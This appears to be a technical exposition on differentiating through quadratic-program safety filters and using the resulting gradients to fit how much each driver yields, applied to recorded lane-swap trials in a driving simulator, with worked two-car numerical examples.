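$$Hu+q+A^\top\lambda=0,\qquad \lambda_i\,(a_i^\top u-d_i)=0\ \text{ for every } i .$$

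If $\theta$ changes slightly, $u$ and $\lambda$ must change so that these equations still hold. Let $\partial$ stand for the derivative with respect to $\theta$. The product rule gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
H\,\partial u+A^\top\partial\lambda&=-\big(\partial H\,u+\partial q+\partial A^\top\lambda\big),\\
\lambda_i\,a_i^\top\partial u+(a_i^\top u-d_i)\,\partial\lambda_i&=-\lambda_i\big(\partial a_i^\top u-\partial d_i\big).
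\end{aligned}
$$

For an inactive constraint, $\lambda_i$ is zero and the bracket $a_i^\top u-d_i$ is not, so the second line reduces to $\partial\lambda_i=0$ and the constraint drops out. For an active constraint with a positive multiplier the bracket is zero, and dividing by $\lambda_i$ leaves $a_i^\top\partial u=\partial d_i-\partial a_i^\top u$. The solution has to stay on the edge of the permitted set as the edge moves. Linghu, Liu and Deng (2026), in *A Penalty Approach for Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers*, write out the resulting system, here without equality constraints:

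$$
\begin{bmatrix}H&A_{\text{act}}^\top\\A_{\text{act}}&0\end{bmatrix}
\begin{bmatrix}\partial u\\\partial\lambda_{\text{act}}\end{bmatrix}
=-\begin{bmatrix}\partial H\,u+\partial q+\partial A_{\text{act}}^\top\lambda_{\text{act}}\\\partial A_{\text{act}}\,u-\partial d_{\text{act}}\end{bmatrix},
$$

where the subscript keeps only the active constraints. The unknowns enter linearly, so one linear solve yields the change in the controls and in the multipliers.

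Take the two approaching cars again, with desired controls $1$ and $-1$ and the constraint $u_1-u_2\le0.75$. Leave out regularisation and slack, and halve the objective, which does not move its minimum. The KKT equations are

$$w_1(u_1-1)+\lambda=0,\qquad(1-w_1)(u_2+1)-\lambda=0,\qquad u_1-u_2=0.75 .$$

Start from the guess $w_1=0.5$. The predicted controls are $0.375$ and $-0.375$, and the multiplier is $0.3125$. Differentiating each equation with respect to $w_1$ gives

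$$0.5\,\partial u_1+\partial\lambda=0.625,\qquad0.5\,\partial u_2-\partial\lambda=0.625,\qquad\partial u_1-\partial u_2=0 .$$

The solution is $\partial u_1=\partial u_2=1.25$ and $\partial\lambda=0$. A larger weight on car 1 lets it go faster, and car 2 has to slow by the same amount.

Suppose that the recorded controls are $0$ and $-0.75$, which a weight of 0.2 would produce. Both predictions are too high by 0.375. The gradient of half the squared error is $0.375\times1.25+0.375\times1.25=0.9375$. It is positive, so $w_1$ should fall. The predictions are linear in $w_1$, so the curvature of the loss is constant, at $1.25^2+1.25^2=3.125$. A Newton step, which divides the gradient by the curvature, lowers $w_1$ by 0.3, to 0.2. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 would reach only 0.41 after one step and need several more.

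### One solve for all parameters

With thousands of parameters, solving the system once for each would still be slow. The outer problem only needs the gradient of a single number, the loss $\ell$, and this allows a shortcut. Let $K$ be the matrix of the linear system, and let $r_\theta$ be the derivative of the KKT equations with respect to $\theta$ while $u$ and $\lambda$ stay fixed. The chain rule gives

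$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta}=-\begin{bmatrix}\nabla_u\ell\\0\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top}K^{-1}r_\theta=\eta^\top r_\theta,\qquad\text{where}\quad K^\top\eta=-\begin{bmatrix}\nabla_u\ell\\0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The vector $\eta$ is the adjoint variable. It depends on the prediction error but not on the choice of parameter, so solving for $\eta$ once is enough for all parameters, and each gradient then requires only a multiplication.

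In the two-car example, $\eta=(-0.75,\,-0.75,\,0)$. The derivative of the KKT equations with respect to $w_1$ is $(-0.625,\,-0.625,\,0)$, and its product with $\eta$ is 0.9375, as before. For car 1's desired control, the derivative is $(-0.5,\,0,\,0)$ and the gradient is 0.375. For the limit of 0.75 on the closing speed, the derivative is $(0,\,0,\,-1)$ and the gradient is zero. It is zero because both predicted controls are too high by the same amount, whereas changing the limit would push them in opposite directions. The model predicts the right total reduction in speed but divides it wrongly between the cars, so the gradient leaves the margin function unchanged.

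The same works for whole matrices. Song, Schwan and colleagues (2026), in *CuPIQP*, list the gradients with respect to all the data of a quadratic program. In the notation used here,

$$\nabla_q\ell=\eta_u,\qquad\nabla_d\ell=-\eta_\lambda,\qquad\nabla_H\ell=\tfrac12\big(\eta_uu^\top+u\eta_u^\top\big),\qquad\nabla_A\ell=\lambda\eta_u^\top+\eta_\lambda u^\top .$$

Automatic differentiation software passes these gradients back to whatever code computed $H$, $q$, $A$ and $d$, including a neural network that produces the deviation weights. Frey, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025) found in *Differentiable Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* that one adjoint solve was about four times faster than computing the derivative with respect to every parameter in a control problem with 113 parameters.

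### When the derivative exists

The linear system has a unique solution if the filter has a unique solution, the active constraints are linearly independent, and every active constraint has a positive multiplier (strict complementarity).

A positive definite $H$ guarantees a unique solution, so the joint filter needs the small penalty $\beta_1\|u_i\|^2$ to keep $H$ positive definite when one agent's weight is zero.

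Dependent constraints can arise when two rules forbid the same thing. Suppose a driver who wants to travel at 30 metres per second is limited to 25 by both a road sign and the gap to the car in front. The speed is unique, but the multiplier of 5 can be assigned to the sign, to the gap, or split between them. Raising only one limit has no effect, while lowering it slows the driver, so the derivative differs between the two directions.

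Strict complementarity fails if the driver wants to travel at exactly 25 and the limit is 25. The constraint holds with equality but does not change the driver's choice. As the limit increases, the chosen speed rises one for one up to 25 and then stays flat, so the graph has a kink at 25 and no derivative there.

A single record rarely lands exactly on a kink, but the design of a filter can make strict complementarity fail routinely. In the 2024 filter of Remy and colleagues, the slack $\epsilon$ is zero whenever the barrier constraint is inactive, so the constraint $\epsilon\ge0$ holds with equality. The quadratic penalty on the slack has zero slope at $\epsilon=0$, so the multiplier of $\epsilon\ge0$ is also zero. Strict complementarity therefore fails whenever there is no danger, and the unreduced system has a row of zeros. The predicted controls are still differentiable there, so the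 problem is purely numerical. Deleting $\epsilon\ge0$ fixes it without changing any prediction, because a negative slack would both tighten the barrier inequality and incur a penalty. Some solvers avoid the singular matrix without this change. For example, Song and colleagues' solver adds small regularisation terms to the diagonal, which makes the gradient slightly approximate.

Degeneracy is more troublesome in large problems with many constraints near their bounds. Linghu and colleagues replace the constraints with smooth penalties only when computing the derivative, which leaves a positive definite system with no more unknowns than there are controls. They tested this on investment portfolios, where many holdings are zero and strict complementarity often fails. At the longest planning horizon, their backward pass (the computation of the gradient) took 0.11 seconds, compared with 39 seconds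 for a method that differentiates the KKT system. A filter with two cars and one constraint would gain little from this speed-up because its system has only three unknowns.

### When the constraint is inactive

If the desired controls are instead $0.3$ and $-0.3$, the gap closes at 0.6, which is below the limit of 0.75, so the filter returns the desired controls for every value of $w_1$. The derivative is therefore zero, and so is the gradient, whatever the recorded controls were. Such a record contributes nothing to the estimate of the weight, and data made up only of such records cannot identify it. In their plots of learned weights, Remy and colleagues shade the relative states in which the filter is inactive. The network still outputs a weight in those states, but extrapolates it from other situations.

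Regularisation changes this because it shrinks the desired control by a factor that depends on the weight, $w_i/(w_i+0.1)$ at $\beta_1=0.1$, even when neither car has to yield. Suppose the cars apply their desired controls of exactly $0.3$ and $-0.3$. At $w_1=0.2$ the model predicts about $0.2$ and $-0.27$, and the gradient is $-0.03$, so gradient descent raises $w_1$. The loss is smallest at $w_1=0.5$. Records of free driving therefore pull the weights towards an even split, although they hold no information about who yields. Leaving these records out of the loss or using a much smaller $\beta_1$ prevents this.

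A zero gradient can also come from a bad guess. If the desired controls are still $1$ and $-1$ but the unknown is the slope $\theta_1$ of the margin function, the constraint is $u_1-u_2\le0.75\,\theta_1$. The recorded controls of $0$ and $-0.75$ correspond to $\theta_1=1$. If the initial guess is $\theta_1=3$, the limit is 2.25, the constraint is inactive, and the model predicts that both cars keep their desired controls. This prediction contradicts the recorded controls, but the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stays at 3. A different starting point solves this in one dimension, but with many parameters and thousands of records, it is harder to tell which guesses are stuck.

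### Smoothing with an interior-point method

An interior-point method solves a constrained problem by approaching the edge of the permitted set from inside. It replaces complementary slackness with

$$\lambda_i\,(d_i-a_i^\top u)=\kappa ,$$

where $\kappa$ is a small positive number, and reduces $\kappa$ towards zero as it converges. For any positive $\kappa$, every constraint exerts some push, even one with room to spare, and the solution varies smoothly with the parameters.

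Tracy and Manchester (2024), in *On the Differentiability of the Primal-Dual Interior-Point Method*, use this to obtain smooth gradients. Their method first solves the quadratic program to a tight tolerance and returns the solution as the prediction. It then takes a few Newton steps back to a chosen $\kappa$ and computes the derivatives there. They tested it on a block that rests on a table until the applied force overcomes gravity or friction. An optimiser had to find the vertical force that gives the block a set acceleration. With exact gradients, the optimiser made no progress when it started from a force too weak to move the block, because the gradient there was zero. With the smooth gradients at $\kappa=0.01$, it found the right force from every starting point.

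The stuck guess of $\theta_1=3$ has the same structure. With $w_1=0.2$ and $\kappa=0.01$, the smoothed derivative gives a gradient of about 0.18 instead of zero, so gradient descent correctly lowers $\theta_1$.

But smoothing also produces gradients where there is nothing to learn. Suppose the desired controls are again $0.3$ and $-0.3$, with $w_1=0.5$, and car 1's recorded control is 0.2 because its driver was distracted. The exact gradient in $w_1$ is zero. At $\kappa=0.01$ the smoothed derivative of both controls is 0.14, so the loss has a gradient of about 0.014, and fitting $w_1$ treats the distraction as a readiness to yield. With the original desired controls, where the constraint is active, the smoothed derivative is 1.28 instead of 1.25, a minor error. For the driver who wants to travel at exactly the speed limit, the solution has a kink, and the smoothed derivative with respect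 to the limit is one half for every $\kappa$, midway between the slopes on either side.

Frey and colleagues offer a variant that smooths both the prediction and its derivative by stopping the solver at a positive barrier parameter. The gradient is then the gradient of the loss that the analyst computes, but the predicted actions stay slightly away from the edge of the permitted set. In the two-car example, the gap would close at 0.72 instead of 0.75. Tracy and Manchester smooth only the derivative, so their gradient doesn't match the loss, and on noisy data gradient descent can settle slightly away from the minimum. For fitting preferences, it seems sensible to start with a fairly large $\kappa$, to get away from bad guesses, and finish with one close to zero.

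### Infeasible problems and slack

During fitting, a margin can grow until no available control satisfies the constraint. *TurboMPC* (Bravo-Palacios, Zhang et al., 2026) notes that if the solver crashes on such a problem, the gradient is undefined and training stops. Adding slack to the constraint prevents this, but the penalty on the slack affects the gradient.

Tracy and Manchester add a linear penalty of $\rho$ per unit of constraint violation and call the resulting problem an elastic quadratic program. Their specialised solver needs only 5–20% more time for it than for the original problem. If the original problem is feasible and $\rho$ exceeds the constraint's multiplier, both problems have the same solution. In the two-car example, any $\rho$ above 0.3125 is enough, whereas the quadratic penalty of Remy and colleagues always lets the cars exceed the limit by a tiny amount.

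With a fixed penalty per unit of violation, the multiplier cannot rise above $\rho$ once a violation occurs, and the predicted controls stop depending on the limit. If $\rho$ were 0.2, the cars would apply $0.6$ and $-0.6$ whether the limit was 0.75 or 0.8, and the gradient with respect to the margin would be zero. A quadratic penalty keeps some dependence on the limit. Neither penalty helps when the problem is infeasible because both cars are already braking as hard as they can, since small changes in the weights or the margin then do not alter the prediction.

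A different approach differentiates a larger problem, the homogeneous embedding, whose solution provides either an optimal action or a certificate that none exists. *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* (2026) contrasts this embedding with direct differentiation of the KKT conditions, which requires a feasible problem. *Differentiating Through a Quadratic Cone Program* (Healey, Nobel and Boyd, 2025) applies the embedding to quadratic cone programs, a wider class than quadratic programs. Slack is the better choice for modelling people, because a driver with no safe option still acts, and a certificate of infeasibility does not predict that action.

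### Problems with several solutions

The filter is convex because its constraint is linear in the control. Model predictive control, in which an agent plans several seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again, often leads to non-convex problems. Suppose an obstacle occupies the lateral positions between $-1$ and $1$, and a driver moves to the free position nearest the desired one. If the desired position is $0.1$, the driver passes at $1$, and if it is $-0.1$, at $-1$. The prediction jumps by 2 when the desired position crosses zero, yet its derivative is zero on both sides. If the recorded driver passed on the other side, implicit differentiation doesn't show that a small change in the desired position would correct the prediction, because it describes only how one local solution moves. Smoothing the constraint doesn't reliably help, since the two routes remain separate.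 The usual remedy is to start the solver from several initial guesses, or from the recorded trajectory.

Curved constraints also make it easy to compute the wrong derivative. Many solvers for nonlinear problems replace the matrix of second derivatives with an approximation that is faster to compute. They can still find the right solution, but the derivative depends on the exact matrix. For example, suppose a driver must stay outside a circle of radius 1 but wants to be at a point half a unit from its centre, so the driver moves to the nearest allowed point. If the desired position shifts slightly sideways, the predicted position moves twice as far along the circle. A calculation that ignores the circle's curvature wrongly predicts that both move the same distance. Frey and colleagues compared such an approximation with finite differences on a nonlinear control problem and found its derivatives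 "completely off". They recommend using one solver with an approximation to find the solution quickly, and a second to compute the derivative at that solution with the exact matrix. For a convex quadratic program the exact matrix is $H$, so this problem does not arise.

### Unrolling the solver

Unrolling treats the solver as a sequence of calculations and differentiates each step. A simple solver for the two-car filter starts with a multiplier of zero and raises it by an eighth of the remaining violation at each step. At $w_1=0.5$, each step halves the distance to the correct multiplier. The derivative of car 1's control with respect to $w_1$ also converges, reaching 1.09 after three steps and 1.249 after ten. Each value is the correct derivative of the control predicted at that step, before the solver has fully converged.

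The backward pass needs the intermediate values of all these steps, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Tracy and Manchester add that numerical precision decays over a long chain of steps, and that branches in the code can interrupt the derivative. Frey and colleagues also prefer implicit differentiation, because it uses less memory and computation. Implicit differentiation needs only the solution and the problem data, but it is accurate only if the solver has converged.

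*Learning Sampling Distribution and Safety Filter for Autonomous Driving with VQ-VAE* (Idoko, Sharma and Singh, 2024) unrolls its solver because the network it trains supplies the solver's starting point as well as the parameters of a barrier function. Implicit differentiation cannot improve the starting point, which does not appear in the KKT conditions. Every step of the solver is differentiable and needs no matrix factorisation. This reason for unrolling rarely applies to inferring preferences, because a starting point is not a safety preference and, in a convex filter, has no effect on the final prediction.

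| Method | Memory | Accuracy | Behaviour at a kink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit differentiation | Solution and problem data | Exact if the solver has converged and the derivative exists | Undefined at the kink; the gradient may be zero on one side |
| Unrolling | Intermediate values of every solver step | Exact for the unfinished prediction; approaches the true derivative with more steps | Depends on the branch the solver took; zero gradients remain |
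| Interior-point smoothing | Same as implicit differentiation | Biased by an amount that depends on $\kappa$ | Smooth, with non-zero gradients on both sides |

### Solvers in practice

The early software handled narrow classes of problem. Frey and colleagues recount that Amos and Kolter's OptNet of 2017 was limited to quadratic programs. In 2019, Agrawal and colleagues extended optimisation layers to convex problems written in a modelling language, and in 2020 Jin and colleagues differentiated unconstrained control problems through Pontryagin's maximum principle. A model of safe behaviour needs constraints, particularly active ones, which can slow a solver considerably. When Frey and colleagues tightened the control limits in batches of 128 control problems, the time to solve a batch rose from 59 to 1,697 milliseconds for mpc.pytorch, an older differentiable solver, and from 8.6 to 15.7 milliseconds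 for their own solver, acados.

Graphics processors now solve thousands of such problems at once. Song and colleagues used their solver to tune the controller of a small simulated quadrotor. Each training step required solving 10,240 quadratic programs and took 1.24 seconds, including 0.07 seconds for the backward pass. Across the solver variants they compared, solving the programs took 60–94% of the training time. A faster solver would therefore speed up preference fitting more than a faster gradient computation, which would save little time.

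Their comparison is also reassuring about accuracy. Five solver variants, with different formulations and differentiation code, produced nearly identical learning curves, and each reduced the tracking error from 187 to 55 millimetres. The solvers differed more in reliability. QPAX, which Tracy and Manchester released and Remy and colleagues cite for solving many filters in parallel, failed to converge on 56 of 16,384 problems from a humanoid robot, and on 215 when the robot had hands, even at a looser tolerance than the others. That is about 1% at worst, but the failures may not be random. If they cluster in crowded scenes with many active constraints, they affect the most informative records about who yields, so an analyst should check the solver's status for each record before averaging the loss.

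Bravo-Palacios and colleagues tested something closer to inferring preferences. They simulated a humanoid robot that balances by model predictive control with 18 known cost weights, recorded 100 demonstrations, and tried to recover the weights from 20 random starting points. After 1,000 gradient steps, the median distance between the recovered and true weight vectors was 0.59, and 19 of the 20 runs came within 1.0. The median squared error in the predicted controls had fallen to 0.00014. The gradients were good enough for the fitted model to reproduce the expert's actions closely, although its weights were still somewhat off. The expert was a predictive controller of the same form as the model, which is an advantage that recordings of human drivers do not offer.

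## Fitting deviation weights to recorded interactions

Once the filter's output has a gradient, ordinary gradient descent can fit the deviation weights. In 2024, Remy and colleagues tested this procedure on artificial data with known weights, which it recovered easily, and then on pairs of people who had to swap lanes in a driving simulator. The results on people were more mixed, partly because different pairs in the same position often did opposite things.

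### One gradient step

The analyst fixes everything in the filter except the weights. A plain gradient step could push a weight outside the range from 0 to 1 or change the sum of the weights. An analyst could take the step anyway and then move to the nearest valid weights. Remy and colleagues instead adjust unrestricted scores $z_1,\dots,z_N$ and convert them with the softmax function,

$$w_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^N e^{z_j}},$$

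which turns any list of numbers into valid weights. One step of the algorithm then goes as follows:

1. Convert the scores to weights.
2. Solve the filter problem for every record in a batch, using these weights.
3. Add up the discrepancies between the predicted and the recorded controls.
4. Differentiate the total with respect to the scores, through both the filter and the softmax, and move the scores a small distance against the gradient.

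In the example of the two approaching cars, equal scores give $w_1=0.5$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_1$ is 0.9375. The derivative of $w_1$ with respect to $z_1$ is $w_1(1-w_1)=0.25$, so the gradient of the loss is about 0.23 with respect to $z_1$ and about $-0.23$ with respect to $z_2$. A gradient descent step with step size 1 lowers $z_1$ and raises $z_2$ by about 0.23, which reduces $w_1$ to 0.385. The next step reduces it to about 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.2.

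The factor $w_1(1-w_1)$ shrinks as $w_1$ approaches 0 or 1. At $w_1=0.99$ it is only 0.01, so learning slows down. No finite scores give a weight of exactly 0 or 1, so the fitted model of a driver who never yields will still yield very slightly, which hardly affects its predictions.

Remy and colleagues allow the discrepancy to be measured by the squared error, the absolute error or the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. They used the Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers, for the human data. The choice of loss matters more when drivers contradict one another.

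### Recovering known weights

Remy and colleagues used the filter itself to generate artificial data. They chose the weights, drew 128 random pairs of states and desired controls, solved the filter for each pair, and added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.1 to the solutions. They did this for two agents on a line that set their speeds and for six agents in a plane that set their accelerations. Starting from random weights and using batches of eight records, the algorithm came close to the true weights after a few passes through the data. In the two-agent test, it also tracked a weight that changed over time.

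A correct implementation should recover the weight from this much data. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, nearly as large as the 0.375 difference in each car's speed between weights of 0.2 and 0.5 in the two-car example, so a single record gives little information about the weight. But if all 128 records had that example's geometry, the standard error of the estimated weight would be only about 0.016. Even if the constraint were active in just a quarter of them, it would be about 0.03.

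The six-agent test is harder. The barrier applied only to the closest pair, so apart from the effect of regularisation, each record gives information about the ratio of just two weights. Six agents form 15 pairs, which leaves an average of eight or nine records per pair. The weights are still recoverable because the pairs share agents. For example, the ratio of agent 1's weight to agent 2's and the ratio of agent 2's to agent 3's together determine the ratio of agent 1's to agent 3's.

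Both tests show that the gradients are correct and that the optimiser finds the right answer when one exists. They do not test how well the filter models people, because the same filter produced the data and the fitting used the true desired controls.

### Weights that depend on the situation

A fixed list of weights suits a dataset in which "agent 1" always means the same person or the same role. In a collection of many drivers the numbering is usually arbitrary, and a driver may yield in one position and press on in another. Remy and colleagues therefore replace the fixed scores with a neural network $h_\theta(x,e)$ that reads the joint state $x$ and, where available, information $e$ about the surroundings, such as a map. The weights become

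$$w(x,e)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(h_\theta(x,e)\big),$$

and the rest of the algorithm stays the same, except that the gradient passes through one more function and adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$.

A weight that a network computes only from positions and speeds describes how people in a given situation tend to share the effort, whereas a fixed weight could describe a trait of one person. The network therefore gives two drivers with opposite temperaments the same weight whenever their cars are in the same relative state.

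### Renumbering the agents

A network that takes a list of agents as input can also learn an absurd rule, such as that the first agent listed gives way. Remy and colleagues rule this out with a symmetry requirement. Reordering the other agents must not change an agent's weight, and if two agents swap places in the list, their weights must swap too.

For two agents the requirement takes a simple form. Describe the situation by the relative state $r$, the second agent's state minus the first's. Renumbering the agents turns $r$ into $-r$, so the weights must satisfy $w_1(r)+w_1(-r)=1$. Any function $\phi$, including a neural network, gives such a weight through

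$$w_1(r)=\tfrac12\Big(1+\tanh\big(\phi(r)-\phi(-r)\big)\Big).$$

Replacing $r$ with $-r$ reverses the sign of the difference and hence of the hyperbolic tangent, so the two weights add up to one. For example, if $\phi(r)=0.4$ and $\phi(-r)=-0.1$, agent 1 gets a weight of 0.73 and agent 2 gets 0.27, regardless of which agent comes first. The formula is equivalent to a softmax over the scores $2\phi(r)$ and $2\phi(-r)$.

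The general construction gives each agent a score that does not depend on how the others are listed. Put agent $i$ first, apply a network $\tilde\phi$ to every possible ordering of the other agents, and add up the results:

$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_{\sigma}\tilde\phi\big(x_i,\sigma(x_{\text{others}})\big),\qquad w_i(x)=\frac{e^{\phi_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j(x)}} .$$

The sum contains every ordering of the other agents, so changing their order only rearranges its terms. However, the number of terms grows factorially with the number of agents. Remy and colleagues describe it as $N-1$ permutations, but their formula sums over $(N-1)!$ orderings for each agent, which takes $N!$ network evaluations for the whole scene. That is 2 evaluations for two agents, 720 for six and over 3.6 million for ten. They consider only small groups and leave larger ones to future work.

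Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2018), in *Janossy Pooling*, had already studied this kind of sum over orderings for neural networks in general and proposed three ways to reduce the computation, all of which also apply to traffic. First, an analyst can put the other agents in a standard order, for instance by distance, so that a scene with six agents needs only six evaluations. Murphy and colleagues warn that this works well only if the order is relevant to the task. Distance probably is, although a driver's weight could then jump when two neighbours become equally far away. Second, the network can take only a few neighbours as input at a time. The six agents then need 30 evaluations with one neighbour per term and 120 with two. But terms with one neighbour cannot represent a habit that depends on a combination, such as yielding only when there is no gap between the next two cars, unless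 a further network processes the sum. Third, the analyst can use one random ordering at each training step, so that the effect of the ordering averages out over training.

In 2026, Remy and colleagues avoided the sum and based their model on AgentFormer, a transformer that forecasts trajectories and treats agents the same regardless of their order.

### The traffic-weaving recordings

Schmerling, Leung and colleagues (2017) collected the human data for *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*. They put 19 pairs of people in a driving simulator and recorded 1,105 trials. In each, the two drivers had to swap lanes within 135 metres of straight road without talking. One car started at 29 metres per second and the other at the same speed or 2 metres per second faster or slower. If the speeds differed, the faster car started 2, 4 or 6 metres behind, so that it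 would draw level after one, two or three seconds. To discourage people from driving as if in a video game, the simulator showed a speedometer, played an engine hum and sounded an alert above 38 metres per second.

A trial lasts about five seconds, so at least one car must change speed quickly. With the elliptical barrier that Remy and colleagues chose, two cars must be at least 9.22 metres apart along the road when their lateral positions cross. If they start level at equal speeds and cross halfway, they have about 2.3 seconds to open this gap, which takes a relative acceleration of about 3.4 metres per second squared.

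Schmerling and colleagues chose the starting positions to make it unclear who should go first, but the drivers still showed a strong preference when the speeds differed. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Faster car starts | Faster car in the left lane passes first | Faster car in the right lane passes first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m behind | 85.7% | 92.8% |
| 4 m behind | 76.2% | 86.9% |
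| 6 m behind | 66.7% | 76.4% |

At equal speeds, the car in the left lane passed first in 38.2% of the trials.

The handcrafted desired control has a sideways part and a part along the road. For the sideways acceleration, Remy and colleagues use

$$u^{\text{des}}_{\text{lat}}=-0.022\,(x_{\text{lon}}+4.7)\,\tanh\big(0.8\,(x_{\text{lat}}-x^{\text{goal}}_{\text{lat}})\big).$$

If $x_{\text{lon}}$ is the distance from the start of the road in metres, a car a full lane away from its goal wants to accelerate sideways at about 0.1 metres per second squared at the start and at about 3 by the end. Along the road, a driver who is behind wants to hold speed. A driver who is ahead or level wants an acceleration of

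$$u^{\text{des}}_{\text{lon}}=1-\tanh(r_{\text{lon}}\dot r_{\text{lon}}),$$

where $r_{\text{lon}}$ is the other car's position minus the driver's own. This is close to 2 when the other car is catching up fast and close to 0 when it is dropping back. Two drivers exactly level at equal speeds both want to accelerate at 1, which would never separate them.

The small network had three hidden layers of sixteen units. It took the four numbers of the relative state as input and passed its output through the two-agent formula. Remy and colleagues trained it for 3,000 passes with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. The inputs did not include the drivers' identities, the history of the encounter or the distance left before the road ended. That distance affects the predictions only through the desired control.

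They trained the model separately on a single trajectory, on the trials in which the cars started level at equal speeds, on the trials in which a faster car came from behind and overtook, and on the whole dataset. In every case they added a left-right mirrored copy of each record to remove any effect of the starting lane.

### A single trajectory

In the single trajectory, a red car starts behind a blue car, moving 2 metres per second faster, then overtakes it and changes lanes first. The red car's fitted weight is high at first because its driver does not yet need to change lanes and so stays close to the desired control. The weight falls after the red car overtakes, since its driver now wants to change lanes but the blue car is in the way. The blue car brakes early to let the red car pass, and its weight is low then. These weights match how an observer would describe the scene.

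The exercise is weak evidence, though, as Remy and colleagues acknowledge by calling it a sanity check. Five seconds of driving at ten records per second gives about 50 records to fit a network with over 600 adjustable parameters. The weights also change substantially within those five seconds, much as the estimated social value orientation did during a merge.

The trajectory is more useful as a test of the symmetry construction. An unconstrained network gave poor results when the two cars exchanged positions, a configuration absent from the recording. After Remy and colleagues added copies of the records with the cars renumbered, it gave nearly the same weights as the symmetric network, which did not need the copies. For two agents, the construction saves some data preparation and makes the symmetry exact, but adding the copies gives nearly the same result. With six agents, adding a copy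 for every numbering would multiply the data by 720, so building the symmetry into the network becomes more attractive, provided that it takes little compute.

### Faster cars from behind

In the trials where the faster car overtook, the network gave it a much larger weight than the slower car at the same position along the road, meaning that the slower car yields. Because Remy and colleagues selected these trials by their outcome, the result shows that the method can recover a consistent pattern from the data, but not that slower drivers generally yield.

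The whole dataset is better evidence for that, because it also contains the trials in which the slower car went first. The weights learned from it looked much like those from the overtaking trials, and Remy and colleagues conclude that the model captured the bias in the data. This fits the counts by Schmerling and colleagues, in which the faster car passed first about 81% of the time, averaged over the six starting conditions with unequal speeds.

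### Level starts and contradictory drivers

In the trials with level starts, the network assigned both cars a weight of one half in every relative state, which makes it equivalent to the unweighted filter. Remy and colleagues attribute this failure to contradictory behaviour, since nothing at the start indicates who should go first and the driver who yields varies between trials. *Who's Responsible?*, a poster by Remy and Leung on the same work, gives this failure as the reason for their interest in a probabilistic model.

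A small calculation shows how contradictions average out. Take the two approaching cars again, and suppose that half the recorded pairs behave according to $w_1=0.2$ and half according to $w_1=0.8$. The recorded speeds are $(0,-0.75)$ in the first half of the pairs and $(0.75,0)$ in the second. For a single fitted weight $w_1$, the predicted speed of each car is off by $1.25\,(w_1-0.2)$ or $1.25\,(w_1-0.8)$, so the mean squared error is

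$$3.125\left[\tfrac12(w_1-0.2)^2+\tfrac12(w_1-0.8)^2\right]=3.125\left[(w_1-0.5)^2+0.09\right].$$

This measure is smallest at $w_1=0.5$, where it equals 0.28. It is twice as large, 0.56, at 0.2 and 0.8, even though each of those weights describes half the pairs perfectly. The best weight by this measure predicts speeds of $(0.375,-0.375)$, with both cars slowing down equally, which none of the pairs did.

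Bishop (1994), in *Mixture density networks*, pointed out that a network trained on squared error approximates the average of the possible answers, and that the average of several correct answers need not be correct. He noted that this problem is common in inverse problems, where several causes can fit the same observation.

Changing the loss helps only in part. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that absolute error favours the median rather than the mean when demonstrations disagree. With an even mixture, however, every weight between 0.2 and 0.8 gives the same absolute error in this example, so gradient descent that starts from an even split stays there. The Huber loss combines squared and absolute error, but with a threshold of 1, all errors in the example would fall in its quadratic part, and the best weight would again be 0.5.

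If one behaviour is more common, minimising squared error gives a weight closer to that behaviour's but not equal to it. Suppose the faster car has a weight of 0.8 in 81% of encounters and 0.2 in the rest. The best single weight is then about 0.69. This is on the same side of 0.5 as the majority's weight, which may be why the model trained on the whole dataset looked sensible, but it understates how one-sided each encounter was. Minimising absolute error would give 0.8, which is correct for the majority but far too high for the rest.

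A fitted weight therefore does not separate how much people yield from how often they do. A value of 0.6 could mean that every pair splits the effort slightly unevenly, or that agent 1 has a weight of 0.8 in two thirds of encounters and 0.2 in the rest. The remaining errors distinguish the two cases. In the two-car example, without noise, the mean squared error is zero in the first case and 0.25 in the second. A plot of these errors should show one cluster in the first case and two in the second.

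Averaging has a less severe effect here than in robot control, where a robot trained on people passing an obstacle on the left and on the right may learn to drive straight into it. The joint filter's prediction avoids this because it satisfies the shared constraint for any weights, up to the slack. Averaging becomes dangerous when a robot carries out only its own half of the prediction and relies on the person for the rest. If a robot in place of car 2 approaches at 0.375 and the driver of car 1 does not yield and keeps going at 0.75, the gap closes at 1.125, well above the limit of 0.75. If the driver stops, the robot has slowed down more than it needed to.

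### When averaging matters

Whether averaging is harmful depends on how well the inputs predict the behaviour. Yang (2026), in *ElevateHead*, tested this in simulation with a policy that learned from demonstrations to pass an obstacle. When the demonstrations took two routes and the inputs didn't indicate which to take, methods that picked one route had a success rate 72 percentage points higher than a method that averaged. With a single route there was almost no difference. When a small offset in the starting position indicated the route, the gap shrank to 13 points or vanished, depending on the size of the offset. The overtaking trials resemble this last case, since the speeds and positions largely determine who goes first, while the level starts resemble the case with two routes and no indication of which to take.

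This pattern may not hold generally. Yang could not use measures of ambiguity to predict how much averaging would hurt performance on other tasks. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found little such ambiguity in standard robot simulation benchmarks, where ordinary regression remained competitive. Averaging is probably a bigger problem in lane swaps designed to be ambiguous than in most traffic, where signs, lanes and habits settle many conflicts in advance.

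Averaging alone may not explain the constant weights either. At the exact start, the training set-up guarantees an even split whatever the drivers do. When the cars are level and equally fast, only the lateral entries of $r$ are non-zero, so mirroring the road turns $r$ into $-r$, just as renumbering the cars does. The symmetric formula requires $w_1(-r)=1-w_1(r)$, while the mirrored copies of the recordings push $w_1(-r)$ and $w_1(r)$ towards the same value. Both conditions hold only if $w_1(r)=1/2$. In the original recordings, the car in the right lane went first in 62% of trials at equal speeds, but the mirrored copies erased this mild preference.

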